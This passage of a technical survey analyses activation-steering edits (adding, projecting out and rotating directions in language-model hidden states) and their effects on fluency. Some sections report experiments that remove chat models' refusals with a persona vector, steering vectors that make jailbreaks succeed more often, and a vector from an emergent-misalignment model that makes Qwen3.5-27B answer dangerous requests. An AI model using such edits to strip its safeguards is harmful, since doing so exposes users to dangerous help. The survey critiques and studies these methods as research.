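Researchers therefore often repeat the edit through the whole network. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) did this for a behaviour in which a model's replies derail. It took a direction from layer 40 and projected it out at all 80 layers, in two tests on separate halves of the items. Most of the behaviour disappeared, but 9 replies in one test and 5 in the other still derailed. Removing a random direction preserved the behaviour, although it changed the wording of 42 and 44 of the 50 replies. Counting altered replies is therefore a poor way to measure whether an edit worked, since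 small edits can change the wording without changing the behaviour.

*A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) goes further and removes its direction, which stands for giving in to the user, at three points in every layer, so no block can pass a signal along d to the next. This also changes the model's first answer, before the user objects, so the paper compares only questions that the model answered correctly both with and without the edit. As a control, it also removes a direction that had failed an earlier check of whether it represented the behaviour. This direction is a stronger control than a random one because it came from the same kind of data as the capitulation direction.

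Later parts of the network may also appear to repair the damage. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) describes self-repair as later components compensating when researchers disable earlier ones. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) offers a simpler explanation. Suppose one component writes 10 units along a direction and a later one writes −0.4 times whatever it reads there, for a total of 6. Disabling the first component also stops the second from writing −4, so the total falls by 6 rather than 10. The second component seems to compensate for the loss, but it applies the same rule in both cases. The evidence for this explanation comes from a single true-or-false task, so it's unclear how much self-repair works this way.

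A model trained with the edit in place has more ways to work around it. If researchers project out d after one block, that block's final matrix receives no training signal along d. Earlier blocks can still learn to write along d if another block reads the information and moves it to other directions before the projection. Later blocks can also write along d again. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) derives the training equations for this case and concludes that lasting removal would require a projection at every later point in the stream.

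### A persona direction and refusal

Research in 2024 traced refusal in chat models to a single direction, and later work found that it involves several dimensions, according to *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (Zhong and Li, 2026). In experiments from June 2026, Zhong and Li tested whether refusal also depends on the model's persona.

Zhong and Li computed a persona vector as the difference in means between prompts for a compliant persona and prompts for an evasive one. Adding this vector to two chat models greatly reduced refusals of harmful requests. They then projected the persona direction out at various layers to see whether refusals returned. The table gives the share of 313 harmful requests that each model refused.

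| Condition | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 97.4% | 69.0% |
| Persona vector added | 1.6% | 31.9% |
| Added, persona direction removed two layers earlier | 1.9% | 28.1% |
| Added, persona direction removed at the same layer | 96.8% | 67.1% |
| Added, persona direction removed two layers later | 85.9% | 75.7% |
| Added, persona direction removed four layers later | 49.8% | 38.3% |
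| Added, random direction removed two layers later | 1.6% | 32.3% |

The recovery at the same layer looks impressive, but it follows almost entirely from the algebra. The code adds the vector and projects it out immediately afterwards:

(h + αd) − ((h + αd)·d)d = h − (h·d)d

The projection removes the added vector, whatever its length, so later layers receive the same state as if the researchers had projected out the persona direction without adding anything. The 96.8% therefore shows that Llama refuses about as often without its normal persona component at that layer as with it. The projection two layers earlier failed because it came before the vector was added and so couldn't remove it.

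Projecting out the persona vector two layers later still restored most refusals, but doing so four layers later restored only about half of them in Llama and few in Qwen. The layers in between had probably read the vector and written its effects along other directions, which the projection does not remove.

Zhong and Li conclude that persona affects refusal in a narrow band of late layers. But they added the vector at only one layer, and removal might work best just after the addition, whichever layer they chose. Repeating the test with the vector added at a different layer each time would distinguish the two explanations.

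The random-direction control shows that not just any projection at that layer restores refusals. But it doesn't match the amount removed, because the random direction is nearly perpendicular to the persona vector, so projecting it out leaves almost all of that vector in place. Zhong and Li also asked the models 50 simple questions, such as the capital of France. Removing the persona direction two layers after the addition caused no refusals or incoherent answers on these questions.

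A model that doesn't refuse a harmful request hasn't necessarily complied with it. With the persona vector added, 56.2% of Llama's replies to the harmful requests were neither refusals nor harmful, and such replies were typically incoherent or off topic. Projecting out the direction at the same layer reduced this share to 1.6% and also reversed the loss of refusals.

The cosine between the persona and refusal directions was −0.18 in Llama and −0.28 in Qwen. Zhong and Li take this as evidence that the persona vector doesn't simply cancel the refusal direction. The angles rule out exact opposites, but adding a long enough persona vector at either angle still reduces the activation's component along the refusal direction, so part of the effect could be direct cancellation.

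### Removing part of a direction, or several

Partial removal takes away a fraction s of the component:

h' = h − s(h·d)d

At s = 0.5, token A becomes (1.5, 4) and token B becomes (15, 40). Every token keeps the same fraction of its component. For s between 0 and 1, the component never changes sign, although it can with subtraction. At s = 2, the edit is the mirror reflection that Householder pseudo-rotation builds on. A negative s strengthens the component.

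Repeating a partial removal removes more of the component. Removing 10% of what remains at each of ten layers leaves about 35% of the original component, if no layer writes along d in between. A setting that is mild at one layer can therefore be strong across a whole network.

Removing several directions takes more care if they overlap. Take token C, (3, 4, 12), with the directions (1, 0, 0) and (0.6, 0.8, 0). Projecting out the first gives (0, 4, 12). Projecting out the second from that gives (−1.92, 1.44, 12), which again has a component along the first. To remove both, one first replaces them with perpendicular directions that span the same plane, here (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). The edit then subtracts the component along each:

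h' = h − (h·q₁)q₁ − (h·q₂)q₂ − …

For token C this gives (0, 0, 12). The edit removes more of a concept that is spread over several directions, but it also deletes everything else in the subspace they span. INLP's removal of 360 dimensions is an extreme case.

Soft projection avoids an all-or-nothing choice by shrinking each direction by a different amount. Postmus and Abreu (2024), in *Steering Large Language Models using Conceptors*, use a matrix called a conceptor:

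C = R(R + γ⁻²I)⁻¹

R is the average of hhᵀ over example states, I is the identity matrix, and γ is a setting called the aperture. Along each of R's principal directions, let λ be the average squared component of the examples. Multiplying a state by C then keeps a share λ/(λ + γ⁻²) of its component along that direction. To shrink the pattern instead of keeping it, one can multiply by I − C, which the theory of conceptors calls NOT. With γ = 0.1, which worked best in their experiments, γ⁻² is 100:

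| λ | Share that C keeps | Share that I − C keeps |
|---|---|---|
| 900 | 90% | 10% |
| 100 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 1% | 99% |

Projecting out d is the limiting case that keeps 0% along d and 100% along every direction perpendicular to it.

Postmus and Abreu used conceptors to make models perform simple tasks. In GPT-J-6B, the conceptor reached 81.6% accuracy at naming a country's capital, compared with 32.0% for adding the average task state and 63.9% for addition with the shared offset removed. The figures for antonyms were 52.1%, 20.5% and 31.2%. The conceptor needs more example states than a single vector and has an extra setting to tune.

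These results are about keeping a pattern, and removing one could be harder. R is measured from zero rather than from the average state, so the shared offset has a large λ and I − C shrinks it along with the behaviour. Subtracting the average state before multiplying and adding it back afterwards would protect the offset, for the same reason the mean correction helps when projecting out a single direction.

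## Do the four still differ after the model normalises the state?

RMSNorm discards a state's length, so a block receives the same input from any two states that point in the same direction. Add, relative-add and projecting out all turn the state within the plane of h and d, and a rotation in that plane can produce the same direction as any of them. Vu and Nguyen therefore treat addition and projection as restricted forms of rotation. On that view, the four edits differ only in how far they turn each state.

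### Separating the turn from the change in length

Add, relative-add and projecting out leave the remainder r alone and change only the component along d:

h' = (h·d + k)d + r

Here k is α for add, ρ‖h‖ for relative-add and −(h·d) for projecting out. Dividing h' by its length gives

h' / ‖h'‖ = cos θ' · d + sin θ' · r/‖r‖, where tan θ' = ‖r‖ / (h·d + k)

Rotating the state to φ = θ' in its own plane gives exactly this direction. Vu and Nguyen derive the result for addition and projection. It also holds for relative-add, because for any one token relative-add is an addition with α = ρ‖h‖.

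Rotation has the widest range. Projecting out always leaves the state at 90° to d, while add and relative-add can bring it to any angle strictly between 0° and 180°. Rotation can also align the state exactly with d or turn it past d, though turning it past d reverses the part of the state perpendicular to d.

The three other edits also change the length. Because r stays the same, ‖h'‖ sin θ' equals ‖h‖ sin θ, where θ is the angle before the edit, and so

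‖h'‖ / ‖h‖ = sin θ / sin θ'

With α = 5, ρ = 1 or φ = 26.6°, token A ends up at the same angle to d but not at the same length:

| Edit | Token A | Angle of A | Norm of A | Token B | Angle of B | Norm of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (3, 4) | 53.1° | 5 | (30, 40) | 53.1° | 50 |
| Add, α = 5 | (8, 4) | 26.6° | 8.94 | (35, 40) | 48.8° | 53.15 |
| Relative-add, ρ = 1 | (8, 4) | 26.6° | 8.94 | (80, 40) | 26.6° | 89.44 |
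| Rotate in own plane, φ = 26.6° | (4.47, 2.24) | 26.6° | 5 | (44.7, 22.4) | 26.6° | 50 |
| Project out | (0, 4) | 90° | 4 | (0, 40) | 90° | 40 |

RMSNorm with all gains at 1 turns (8, 4) and (4.47, 2.24) into the same vector, (1.26, 0.63). With other gains, the two outputs would still match. Vu and Nguyen call addition and projection approximate rotations because norms after RMSNorm are stable but not constant. But the next block receives the same input from both vectors, apart from a tiny difference due to the constant that prevents division by zero.

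But the rotation angle that matches a given α depends on the state. For token B, α = 5 corresponds to a rotation to 48.8°, so no single angle reproduces the effect of one α on every token. The match also requires rotating in the plane that contains both the state and d. A rotation in a fixed plane moves part of the state along that plane's second direction, which adding a multiple of d cannot do.

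The equivalence applies only to edits made before the normalisation. Vu and Nguyen instead edit the normalised copy of the state, where an addition gives the block a longer input than a rotation does.

### Later layers add to the unnormalised state

Even when the edits are made to the stream itself, they match for only one block. Suppose one researcher adds a vector to every token's state and another rotates each state to the direction that the addition would give it. The next attention block receives the same input and produces the same output in both cases. The model then adds that output to the unnormalised states, which have different lengths, so the resulting states generally point in different directions.

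If the block writes a vector of length 2 at right angles to token A's state, it turns the state by 12.6° after addition (length 8.94) and by 21.8° after rotation (length 5). If the write points away from d, the state's angle to d grows from 26.6° to 39.2° after addition and to 48.4° after rotation. The angle was 53.1° before either edit, so the write undoes less than half of the turn made by addition but most of the turn made by rotation. The MLP in the same layer then receives a different input in each case.

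Projecting out has the opposite problem, because it shortens the state. The same write turns the projected state (0, 4) by 26.6°, but would turn (0, 5), the result of a rotation to 90°, by 21.8°. Later layers could therefore restore the removed component slightly more easily after a projection than after a rotation. The difference is small for states with a low concept score, because projecting out barely shortens them.

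There is an exact way to express this effect. Multiply a state's length by β. The next block writes the same vector u as before, because Norm(βh) = Norm(h), and the stream becomes

βh + u = β(h + u/β)

The next normalisation removes the β outside the brackets, and the same happens at every later block. So making a state β times as long has the same effect on the model's output as keeping its length and dividing every later layer's write by β. Adding to token A's state makes it 1.79 times as long, so each later write has 56% of its usual weight.

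Whether this dilution helps depends on what the later layers write. It protects the edit, and everything else already in the state, from being overwritten, but it also weakens any useful work the later layers still have to do.

### A test at matched concept scores

Aparin and Gaintseva directly tested how much length matters in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (June 2026). They steered seven Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They edited each model's residual stream at a single layer, 75% of the way through the model.

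The concepts came from four datasets: TruthfulQA for truthfulness, SST-2 and IMDB for positive or negative sentiment, and CivilComments for toxicity. For each model and dataset, the researchers computed a difference in means from 256 pairs of examples and used that one direction for every method. They then compared six operations:

| Name in the paper | What it does | Keeps the norm? | Same concept score for every token? |
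|---|---|---|---|
| CAA | Adds αd with one α | No | No |
| CAA-r | Adds αd with one α, then restores the norm | Yes | No |
| CAA-m | Adds αd with a separate α for each token, to reach a target score | No | Yes |
| S | Rotates in the state's own plane to a target score | Yes | Yes |
| AS | Rotates towards d by a set amount, stopping at d | Yes | No |
| SN | Rotates to a target score, then multiplies the norm by β | Only if β = 1 | Yes |

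CAA-m is relative-add with a different ρ for each token. For a target score γ, it uses

α = ‖h‖ (γ√(1 − c²) / √(1 − γ²) − c)

The target scores were 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. For the methods with one setting for all tokens, the researchers searched for the strength that gave the target score on average. The required α varied greatly between models, and Gemma needed a much wider search than the others. The angle for AS varied less because it doesn't depend on the length of the states.

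They measured success with multiple-choice questions for truthfulness and with the share of positive or non-toxic continuations for the other concepts. They measured damage with perplexity on 200 Wikipedia passages and accuracy on 300 MMLU questions.

### Does length carry the concept?

Before steering, Aparin and Gaintseva trained linear probes to recognise each concept from the full state, from the state scaled to unit norm, or from the norm alone. Scaling changed accuracy by no more than 0.9 percentage points in any of the 28 combinations of model and dataset. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for example, accuracy on SST-2 was 92.5% with the full state and 92.4% with the scaled state. Probes that used only the norm scored between 45% and 58%, while guessing gives about 50%.

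This is good evidence that direction carries these concepts, and the result held even in Gemma-2-9B, whose norms varied far more than the other models'. The result is also expected, since the blocks can't detect length. But two of the four datasets cover sentiment, so the test includes only three concepts. A linear probe on a single number also misses some patterns. For example, it would find little if truthful states had middling norms and untruthful ones had very small or very large norms.

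The dilution example shows that a quantity can affect the model's text even if it carries no information about the concept. The steering experiments test this more directly.

### What happened when only the length differed

For any given state, CAA and CAA-r produce the same direction and differ only in length. Their task scores and perplexities stayed close at every target. Restoring the norm after addition therefore had no clear benefit, which counts against the claim that additive steering damages text mainly by changing the norm. *Selective Steering* makes a strong version of that claim, but the two methods in its test also differed in final angle.

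CAA-m and S also give each state the same direction, but here length did matter. The two performed alike at low targets. At high targets, S, which keeps the norm fixed, often had much higher perplexity and lower MMLU accuracy than CAA-m, while task scores stayed similar on average.

The agreement at low targets arises because rotation and addition are almost the same edit until the turn becomes large. If a state starts at right angles to d, an addition that reaches a concept score of 0.3 lengthens it by only 5%, but one that reaches 0.7 lengthens it by 40%.

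SN gives the cleanest test, because it varies the length while holding every direction fixed. The table shows perplexity as a multiple of the unsteered model's, averaged over models and datasets:

| Target concept score | β = 0.9 | β = 1.0 (norm kept) | β = 1.1 | β = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.11 | 1.12 |
| 0.3 | 1.76 | 1.71 | 1.69 | 1.69 |
| 0.5 | 9.82 | 7.98 | 6.88 | 6.21 |
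| 0.7 | 262.5 | 151.8 | 107.2 | 83.5 |

At a score of 0.7, making the state 20% longer cut perplexity by a factor of about 1.8. In the 70-billion-parameter model, perplexity fell from 453 to 282 times the unsteered level.

The improvement from 151.8 to 83.5 times the normal perplexity is large, but the text is unusable at either level. There was also little reason to steer that hard. With the norm kept, the average task gain was 6.0 percentage points at a score of 0.3, 6.7 points at 0.5 and 3.5 points at 0.7. Steering to 0.3 achieved nearly the largest gain with much less damage to the text, and the choice of β hardly affected perplexity there.

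The state's length had little effect on the concept itself. The task gain varied by 0.5 to 2.5 points across the four values of β. A longer state did slightly better at a score of 0.7, and a shorter one did slightly better at 0.1.

### Angles that match only on average

CAA-r and AS both keep the norm and both reached the target concept score on average, but AS did more damage at high targets, where its perplexity was much higher. The two methods differed in how far they turned individual tokens' states. Addition with a single α turns short states further than long ones, while AS turns every state by the same angle unless the state reaches d first.

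The rest of a state's direction also affects perplexity. In a smaller experiment, Aparin and Gaintseva rotated states to the target score and then turned the remainder out of the plane of h and d, keeping both the norm and the concept score fixed. A turn of 0.1 radians (5.7°) raised perplexity by 5% to 6%, and a turn of 0.2 radians raised it by 22% to 23%. Perplexity rose most when the turn was along the directions in which states vary most.

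This supports using the plane of h and d when nothing is known about the other features. It also fits a proof in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* that, for a given norm and concept score, the point in that plane minimises the worst-case change to features perpendicular, or nearly perpendicular, to d. The experiment doesn't count against COAST, because COAST leaves the plane in a direction chosen to do little harm rather than an arbitrary one.

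### Why would a longer state help?

Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that a state's norm partly determines how much information it can hold. A strong edit that uses much of a fixed norm for one concept would then leave less for the context, and increasing the norm would make more room.

After normalisation, the next block receives the same vector for every β. At a concept score of 0.7, the component along d accounts for 49% of that vector's squared length and the remainder for 51%. The extra length therefore doesn't give the context a larger share of that block's input.

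A more precise version of the idea is dilution. Rotating a state from a right angle to a score of 0.7 shrinks its remainder to 71% of its former length, while later layers still write vectors of roughly the usual size. The state's information about the context therefore has less weight relative to what those layers add. CAA-m avoids this by keeping the remainder at its full length. A longer state also reduces the weight of any faulty output that later layers produce from an unfamiliar input. Both effects would lower perplexity, and the experiment can't separate them.

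The results at a score of 0.1 also fit this explanation. The state is close to normal at that score, so later layers probably write mostly useful information, and weakening what they write should do slight harm. Perplexity did rise slightly with β, from 1.10 to 1.12 times the unsteered level.

However, dilution alone doesn't explain why CAA-r, which restores the norm, differed so little from CAA. Adding enough to reach an average score of 0.7 should lengthen ordinary states by about as much as CAA-m does, so CAA-r should have degraded in the same way as S.

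The first token might explain this. Its norm is often enormous, which is partly why the standard deviation of the norm across all prompt tokens ranged from 1.0 to 4.8 times the mean. Adding a vector with the same α for every token hardly turns such a long state, while S, CAA-m and AS turn it as far as any other. If the researchers' code edited this token during the perplexity test, those three methods could have disrupted the many attention heads that rely on it. Later layers would then have added more faulty output to the state, and a longer state would have diluted that output more. This is a guess, but repeating the comparison with the first token left out would test it.

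Making the edit at different layers would test dilution directly. After the last layer, only the final normalisation remains, so two states with the same direction must give the same output whatever their lengths. The benefit of extra length should therefore disappear there, and it should generally be larger when more layers follow the edit. Aparin and Gaintseva steered at only one depth, so their results can't show this pattern.

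The study also used one random seed and two splits of the data. The direction of the effect at high scores still looks reliable, because β = 1.2 gave the lowest perplexity in all 70 reported runs at a score of 0.7. (Seven models, four datasets and two splits would make 56 runs, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.) The size of the effect is less certain, since a few very large values can dominate an average of perplexity ratios. The study also doesn't identify the best length, because the best β at scores of 0.5 and 0.7 was the largest one tested, and the optimum may be well above it.

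### Other direct comparisons

Vu and Nguyen compared rotation, addition and projecting out on refusal in six models. They used each state's own plane, steered at all layers, and tuned the angle for rotation and the coefficients for addition. Rotation and addition changed refusal about equally, while projecting out had a weaker effect, and hardly any in some models.

Given the equivalence, rotation and addition should score about the same once tuning has brought them to similar directions. Their scores were still surprisingly close, and on two of the three measures they were identical in all six models. On one of these, both edits had reached the end of the scale, so a tie was likely. On the other, two separately tuned edits would normally differ on at least a few of the 104 test prompts. Projection's weaker result is little evidence that removing a component is a worse kind of edit, because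 the final angle could be tuned for the other two edits but not for projection. Vu and Nguyen also found addition slower to tune, because it needed a coefficient with no upper limit for each layer, while rotation needed one angle.

In *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, by contrast, addition did clearly worse. Benchmark accuracy was up to 20% higher with COAST than with addition when both had the same effect on the target behaviour. Rotation in the state's own plane did almost as well as COAST, so most of the advantage probably came from keeping the norm and controlling the concept score directly, which both methods do.

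Aparin and Gaintseva found the reverse at high strengths, where CAA-m did better than a rotation to the same score. The number of edited layers may explain the conflict. *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* averages its measure of damage over all layers, which suggests that it edited many of them. Additions at many layers compound, so 5% growth at each of 20 layers would multiply the length by 2.65 and leave later writes with 38% of their usual weight. A single addition at 75% depth causes far less growth. Modest dilution might help a strongly steered model, while heavy dilution might leave its later layers with too little effect. The two studies also steered different behaviours, so the number of layers may not be the whole explanation.

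In October 2026, Zhu and Zhu compared addition and COAST on Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 14 billion parameters and OLMo 3 models with 7 and 32 billion. The five tasks were safety, positive sentiment, politeness and two formats for the final answer to a mathematics problem. For each operation, they used 50 examples to choose the layer and strength that gave the most control while keeping at least 80% of the model's unsteered capability score.

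Editing only a few tokens had an advantage with both operations. Zhu and Zhu don't rank the two operations, and their settings would make a ranking difficult.

For addition they tried strengths of 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10 times the layer's average norm, and for COAST they tried final angles from 10° to 90° in steps of 20°. The table shows what these settings do to a state of average norm at right angles to d:

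| Operation | Turns available |
|---|---|
| Addition | 0.6°, 5.7°, 45°, 84.3° |
| COAST | 0°, 20°, 40°, 60°, 80° |

Addition had no setting between 5.7° and 45°. If a turn of about 20° worked best for a task, only COAST could use it, so COAST could perform better even if the two methods were equally good at the same angle.

These comparisons each leave out at least one of the four operations:

| Study | Add | Relative-add | Rotate | Project out |
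|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aparin and Gaintseva | Yes | Only with ρ recomputed for each token | Yes, in the state's own plane | No |
| Vu and Nguyen | Yes | No | Yes, in the state's own plane | Yes |
| *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* | Yes | No | Yes, in both kinds of plane, plus COAST | No |
| Zhu and Zhu | Yes, scaled to the layer's average norm | No | Only as COAST | No |

No published study seems to compare all four under one protocol. Aparin and Gaintseva came close, but their lowest target score was 0.1. With a target of 0, their formula for CAA-m gives α = −(h·d), which is projecting out. Testing that target, along with a version of relative-add that uses the same ρ for every token, would have covered all four.

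## What do the edits cost in fluency and capability?

As an edit gets stronger, the model's answers usually become repetitive and stray from the question, until they are unreadable. The order of these symptoms varies, and in a long conversation the first sign may be sentences repeated from an earlier reply.

In the last stage of degradation, the output is hardly text. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (Cao, Lou and colleagues, 2026) shows two answers by Qwen3.5-27B to the same question. At a steering strength of 3, the answer opens with the same formatting marker four times in a row. At 5, it opens with a line-break tag and two end-of-text markers.

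### How the trait and the text change with strength

Bas and Novak (2025) ran the widest survey of these effects in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, later renamed *What Can We Actually Steer?* They steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours by adding a difference-in-means vector at layer 15, with strengths from 1 to 20. GPT-4.1 then rated each answer from 0 to 100 for the trait, coherence and relevance to the question.

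As edit strength increased, the trait score peaked at low to moderate strengths and then fell. Coherence and relevance fell throughout, nearly to zero at high strengths. This probably explains much of the fall in the trait score, since a judge can't detect much deception or cheerfulness in incoherent text. A few behaviours, mostly formatting habits, kept benefiting from stronger edits.

Steered answers averaged 49.3 for coherence, compared with about 88 when a prompt asked for the behaviour instead. Their relevance averaged 44.0, compared with 78.6 and 82.4 for the two models that Bas and Novak prompted. These averages cover all trials. If the trials include the highest steering strengths, the averages overstate how much a well-chosen setting reduces coherence and relevance.

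How well steering worked also depended on the behaviour:

| Kind of behaviour | Trait score, steered | Trait score, prompted Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviour, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Stock characters, such as pirates | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Bas and Novak conclude that steering can shift a disposition but can't supply the knowledge needed to play a particular person. That is plausible, but the ranking differs in their account of the strength curves, where stock characters reach some of the highest peaks and personality traits peak lower. They also steered only one layer of one model.

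They also found that vectors built from more examples tolerated stronger edits before the text collapsed. The gap between the positive and negative examples didn't predict how well a vector would work (the correlation across the 50 behaviours was −0.045), so choosing a strength still meant testing each vector at several.

The trait score doesn't always fall at the highest strengths. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) steered a model towards seven modes of questioning, and the score for the target mode kept rising with strength while fluency fell. Perhaps a mode of questioning remains recognisable in damaged text when a personality doesn't. The paper's graph connects only the points with a fluency score above 4.0, so that readers don't mistake the damaged answers for the best ones.

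### What the usual tests miss

Perplexity on fixed text and perplexity of steered output miss different problems. On fixed text, the model receives the correct next word after every prediction, so its mistakes can't compound. When it writes its own answer, one strange word becomes part of the context for the next. A model can therefore predict a Wikipedia article quite well but still become incoherent when writing a page of its own.

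Perplexity of steered output measures the model's own writing, but the unsteered model that scores it gives low probability to unusual text as well as broken text, so a fluent answer in pirate dialect is penalized for the dialect. Text that repeats in a loop scores too well, with a perplexity of about 1.05 if the scoring model gives each repeated token a probability of 0.95.

Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering at the Source*, compared several tests on the same edits. They steered Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B towards and away from six personas, including evil, humorous and passionate ones, and had GPT-4.1-mini rate coherence. Coherence collapsed sooner and more steeply when they added a persona than when they subtracted it. The other tests largely missed this:

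- MMLU accuracy changed by at most 0.5% for five of the six personas, even at strengths where coherence had already collapsed.
- The perplexity of Qwen's output rose by similar amounts in both directions.
- Scores on IFEval, which checks whether answers follow instructions such as a required format, declined modestly and only after coherence had broken down.

MMLU scores don't show the damage because the answers are so short. Suppose an edit gives each token a 0.5% chance of making the answer go wrong. A one-letter answer would be unaffected 99.5% of the time, but a 300-token answer only 22% of the time (0.995³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.22). The scores can also hide damage if the code edits only the tokens of the reply, because the model may choose its letter at the last token of the prompt, which hasn't been edited.

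The ranking of edits by fluency can also depend on the measure. *VISPA* (2026), which steers models towards different human values, compares three ways of applying the edit. One produced the least gibberish and another the least repetition.

### When a low score means the text collapsed

The rate of bad behaviour can fall simply because the model has stopped making sense. Cao and colleagues tested a harmful steering vector on 313 dangerous requests and counted an answer as coherent if a judge model scored it above 50 out of 100.

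| Strength | Coherent answers | Average coherence | Answers both coherent and harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 313 of 313 | 94.05 | 1 |
| 3 | 63 of 313 | 26.43 | 40 |
| 5 | 4 of 313 | 4.30 | 0 |

The model had almost stopped producing answers at a strength of 5, although it looks safest there if you read only the last column. At a strength of 3, only 13% of all answers were coherent and harmful, but these made up 63% of the coherent ones. Readers can't learn either fact from the share of harmful answers alone, so studies should also report the number of coherent answers.

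High steering scores can be misleading. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) steered small models from English to Chinese and found that a high proportion of Chinese in the output could come from a model stuck in a loop. It therefore looked for settings that combined a high proportion of Chinese with little repetition.

Judge models catch many of these failures, but their instructions can bias the scores. The coherence prompt in *Steer Like the LLM* (Heyman and Vandeputte, 2026) allows the top score only for answers with no hallucinations, though it also tells the judge to ignore whether an answer is correct. Hallucination is one of the traits in the paper's tests, so an edit that successfully produces it may lose coherence points for that reason alone.

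### Comparing methods at equal coherence

Any method can raise its trait score by steering harder, up to a point. If one researcher stops at a coherence of 90 and another at 60, their trait scores say little about whose method is better. Heyman and Vandeputte therefore choose a target coherence first and search for the strength that gives it:

1. They start with a range of strengths from 0 to 10 and test the midpoint.
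2. If average coherence is above the target, they keep the upper half of the range. Otherwise, they keep the lower half.
3. They repeat this until the range is narrower than 0.01 or they reach a set number of steps.
4. They take the two tested coherence levels closest to the target, one on each side, and interpolate the trait score between them.

For example, if the trait score is 60 at a coherence of 82 and 70 at a coherence of 77, the estimated trait score at a coherence of 80 is 64.

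They used two coherence targets, 80 and the level the model reached when prompted to show the trait. The results for three vectors in Qwen2.5-7B, each added to the reply's tokens at one layer, show why one target isn't enough.

| Source of the vector | Trait score at coherence 80 | Trait score at prompting's coherence |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 74.8 | 34.8 |
| Training to reproduce prompted hidden states | 73.5 | 50.5 |
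| Training to make the prompted answers likely | 70.9 | 52.3 |

The ranking of the methods reverses as the required coherence rises. Difference in means does slightly better if some confusion is acceptable, but much worse if the text has to be as coherent as a prompted answer. To account for this, Izawa and colleagues take the best trait score available at each of a range of coherence levels, starting at 80, and average those scores.

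The search works only if coherence falls steadily as strength rises, which is what Bas and Novak found. It also uses average coherence, so a score of 80 could mean that every answer is slightly confused, or that one in five is nonsense and the rest are perfect. The second is probably worse for a deployed system.

The ratio of an edit's benefit to its side effects can be misleading, because a weak edit can score well just by having few side effects. *SteeringSafety* (2025), a benchmark of how steering one behaviour affects others, reports such a ratio. In two models, one method scored above 7 for reducing bias, among the better ratios in the benchmark, although it had little effect on bias.

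### Changes in behaviour that nobody asked for

Steering can also change behaviours other than the target while the text stays fluent. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) measures this across 67 behaviours, from coding help to sensitive requests. The researchers first find how far they can steer each behaviour before the text degrades. Within that range, they measure how quickly every other behaviour changes as the steering strength rises. Without the first step, degraded text would look like a change in many behaviours at once.

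A steering vector's side effects are hard to guess from the name of the behaviour it targets. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026), steering towards sycophancy or openness generally made attacks that try to trick a model into harmful answers more successful, but steering towards coordinating with other AIs made them less successful. In *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026), even a vector for concise answers made Qwen2.5-7B easier to attack. A correction confined to one direction gave the best balance between restoring safety and keeping the answers concise.

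Two methods with the same aim can have different side effects. *SteeringSafety* compared two ways of finding a vector to reduce one kind of hallucination in Llama-3.1-8B. One vector also reduced a second kind, while the other made it worse.

Cao and colleagues studied a more serious side effect, emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow bad task, such as writing insecure code, starts to behave badly in unrelated areas. They took a steering vector from such a model and added it to the original Qwen3.5-27B. The steered model gave coherent, harmful answers to 23.3% of the requests in one benchmark and 35.3% in another, across all 16 subject categories. The model trained on insecure code did so for 19.8% and 28.7%. When they instead added a vector built the same way from secure code, the model gave no harmful answers, and all but one of its 613 answers were coherent.

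The control shows that the harm came from what the vector represented, not from steering as such. It's less clear that the result is emergent misalignment. Both benchmarks consist of direct requests for dangerous help, so they mainly measure whether the model still refuses. Cao and colleagues note that earlier researchers distinguished emergent misalignment from a loss of refusals, because a misaligned model may still refuse direct requests while giving disturbing answers to open questions. Cao and colleagues' results are good evidence that a vector from one narrow task can weaken refusals on many subjects, but weaker evidence that the model's values changed more broadly.

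### Editing fewer tokens

Zhu and Zhu limited the damage by editing only a few tokens, starting at the end of the prompt. Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip Per Token*, instead chose tokens at random throughout the text. In Llama 3.1 8B, steering half the tokens kept more than 95% of the reduction in toxicity. For fear and sadness, keeping more than 75% of the effect required steering 70% of the tokens. In Gemma 2 2B, perplexity and repetition rose with the share of tokens steered.

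They kept the strength fixed while changing the share of tokens edited, so editing half the tokens also halved the total steering. A weaker edit at every token might have preserved fluency equally well. They found that the best strength rose as the share of tokens fell, which suggests that strength and frequency can partly replace each other.

Another experiment compared steering random tokens with steering a block of tokens at the start of the text. At a nominal share of one half, steering random tokens had about twice the effect on fear in Llama. But in the block version, a single coin flip decided whether a text got any steering, so half the texts got none, which alone could account for the difference.

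### Letting the state decide

Another option is to edit only the tokens that seem to need it. Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, gave two models system prompts that told them to lie or to dismiss people's feelings, then steered them back towards honesty or compassion. One of their methods leaves a state alone if its component along d is above a threshold m. Below the threshold, it moves the component to a target s:

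h' = h + (s − h·d)d, if h·d < m

On single answers from Llama-3.3-70B, the threshold method hardly differed from adding a fixed vector. Both methods and a variant of the threshold method brought honesty to between about 62 and 77 out of 100, with coherence between 87 and 89. In conversations of 5 to 10 turns, however, the fixed vector made the model repeat itself far more, both within a reply and from one reply to the next. It also reduced scores on general capability tests the most.

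Heyman and Vandeputte adjust the strength continuously. They found that a prompt changes hidden states strongly at some tokens, such as sentence boundaries, and barely at others. To imitate this, they train a small function that sets the strength from the state itself:

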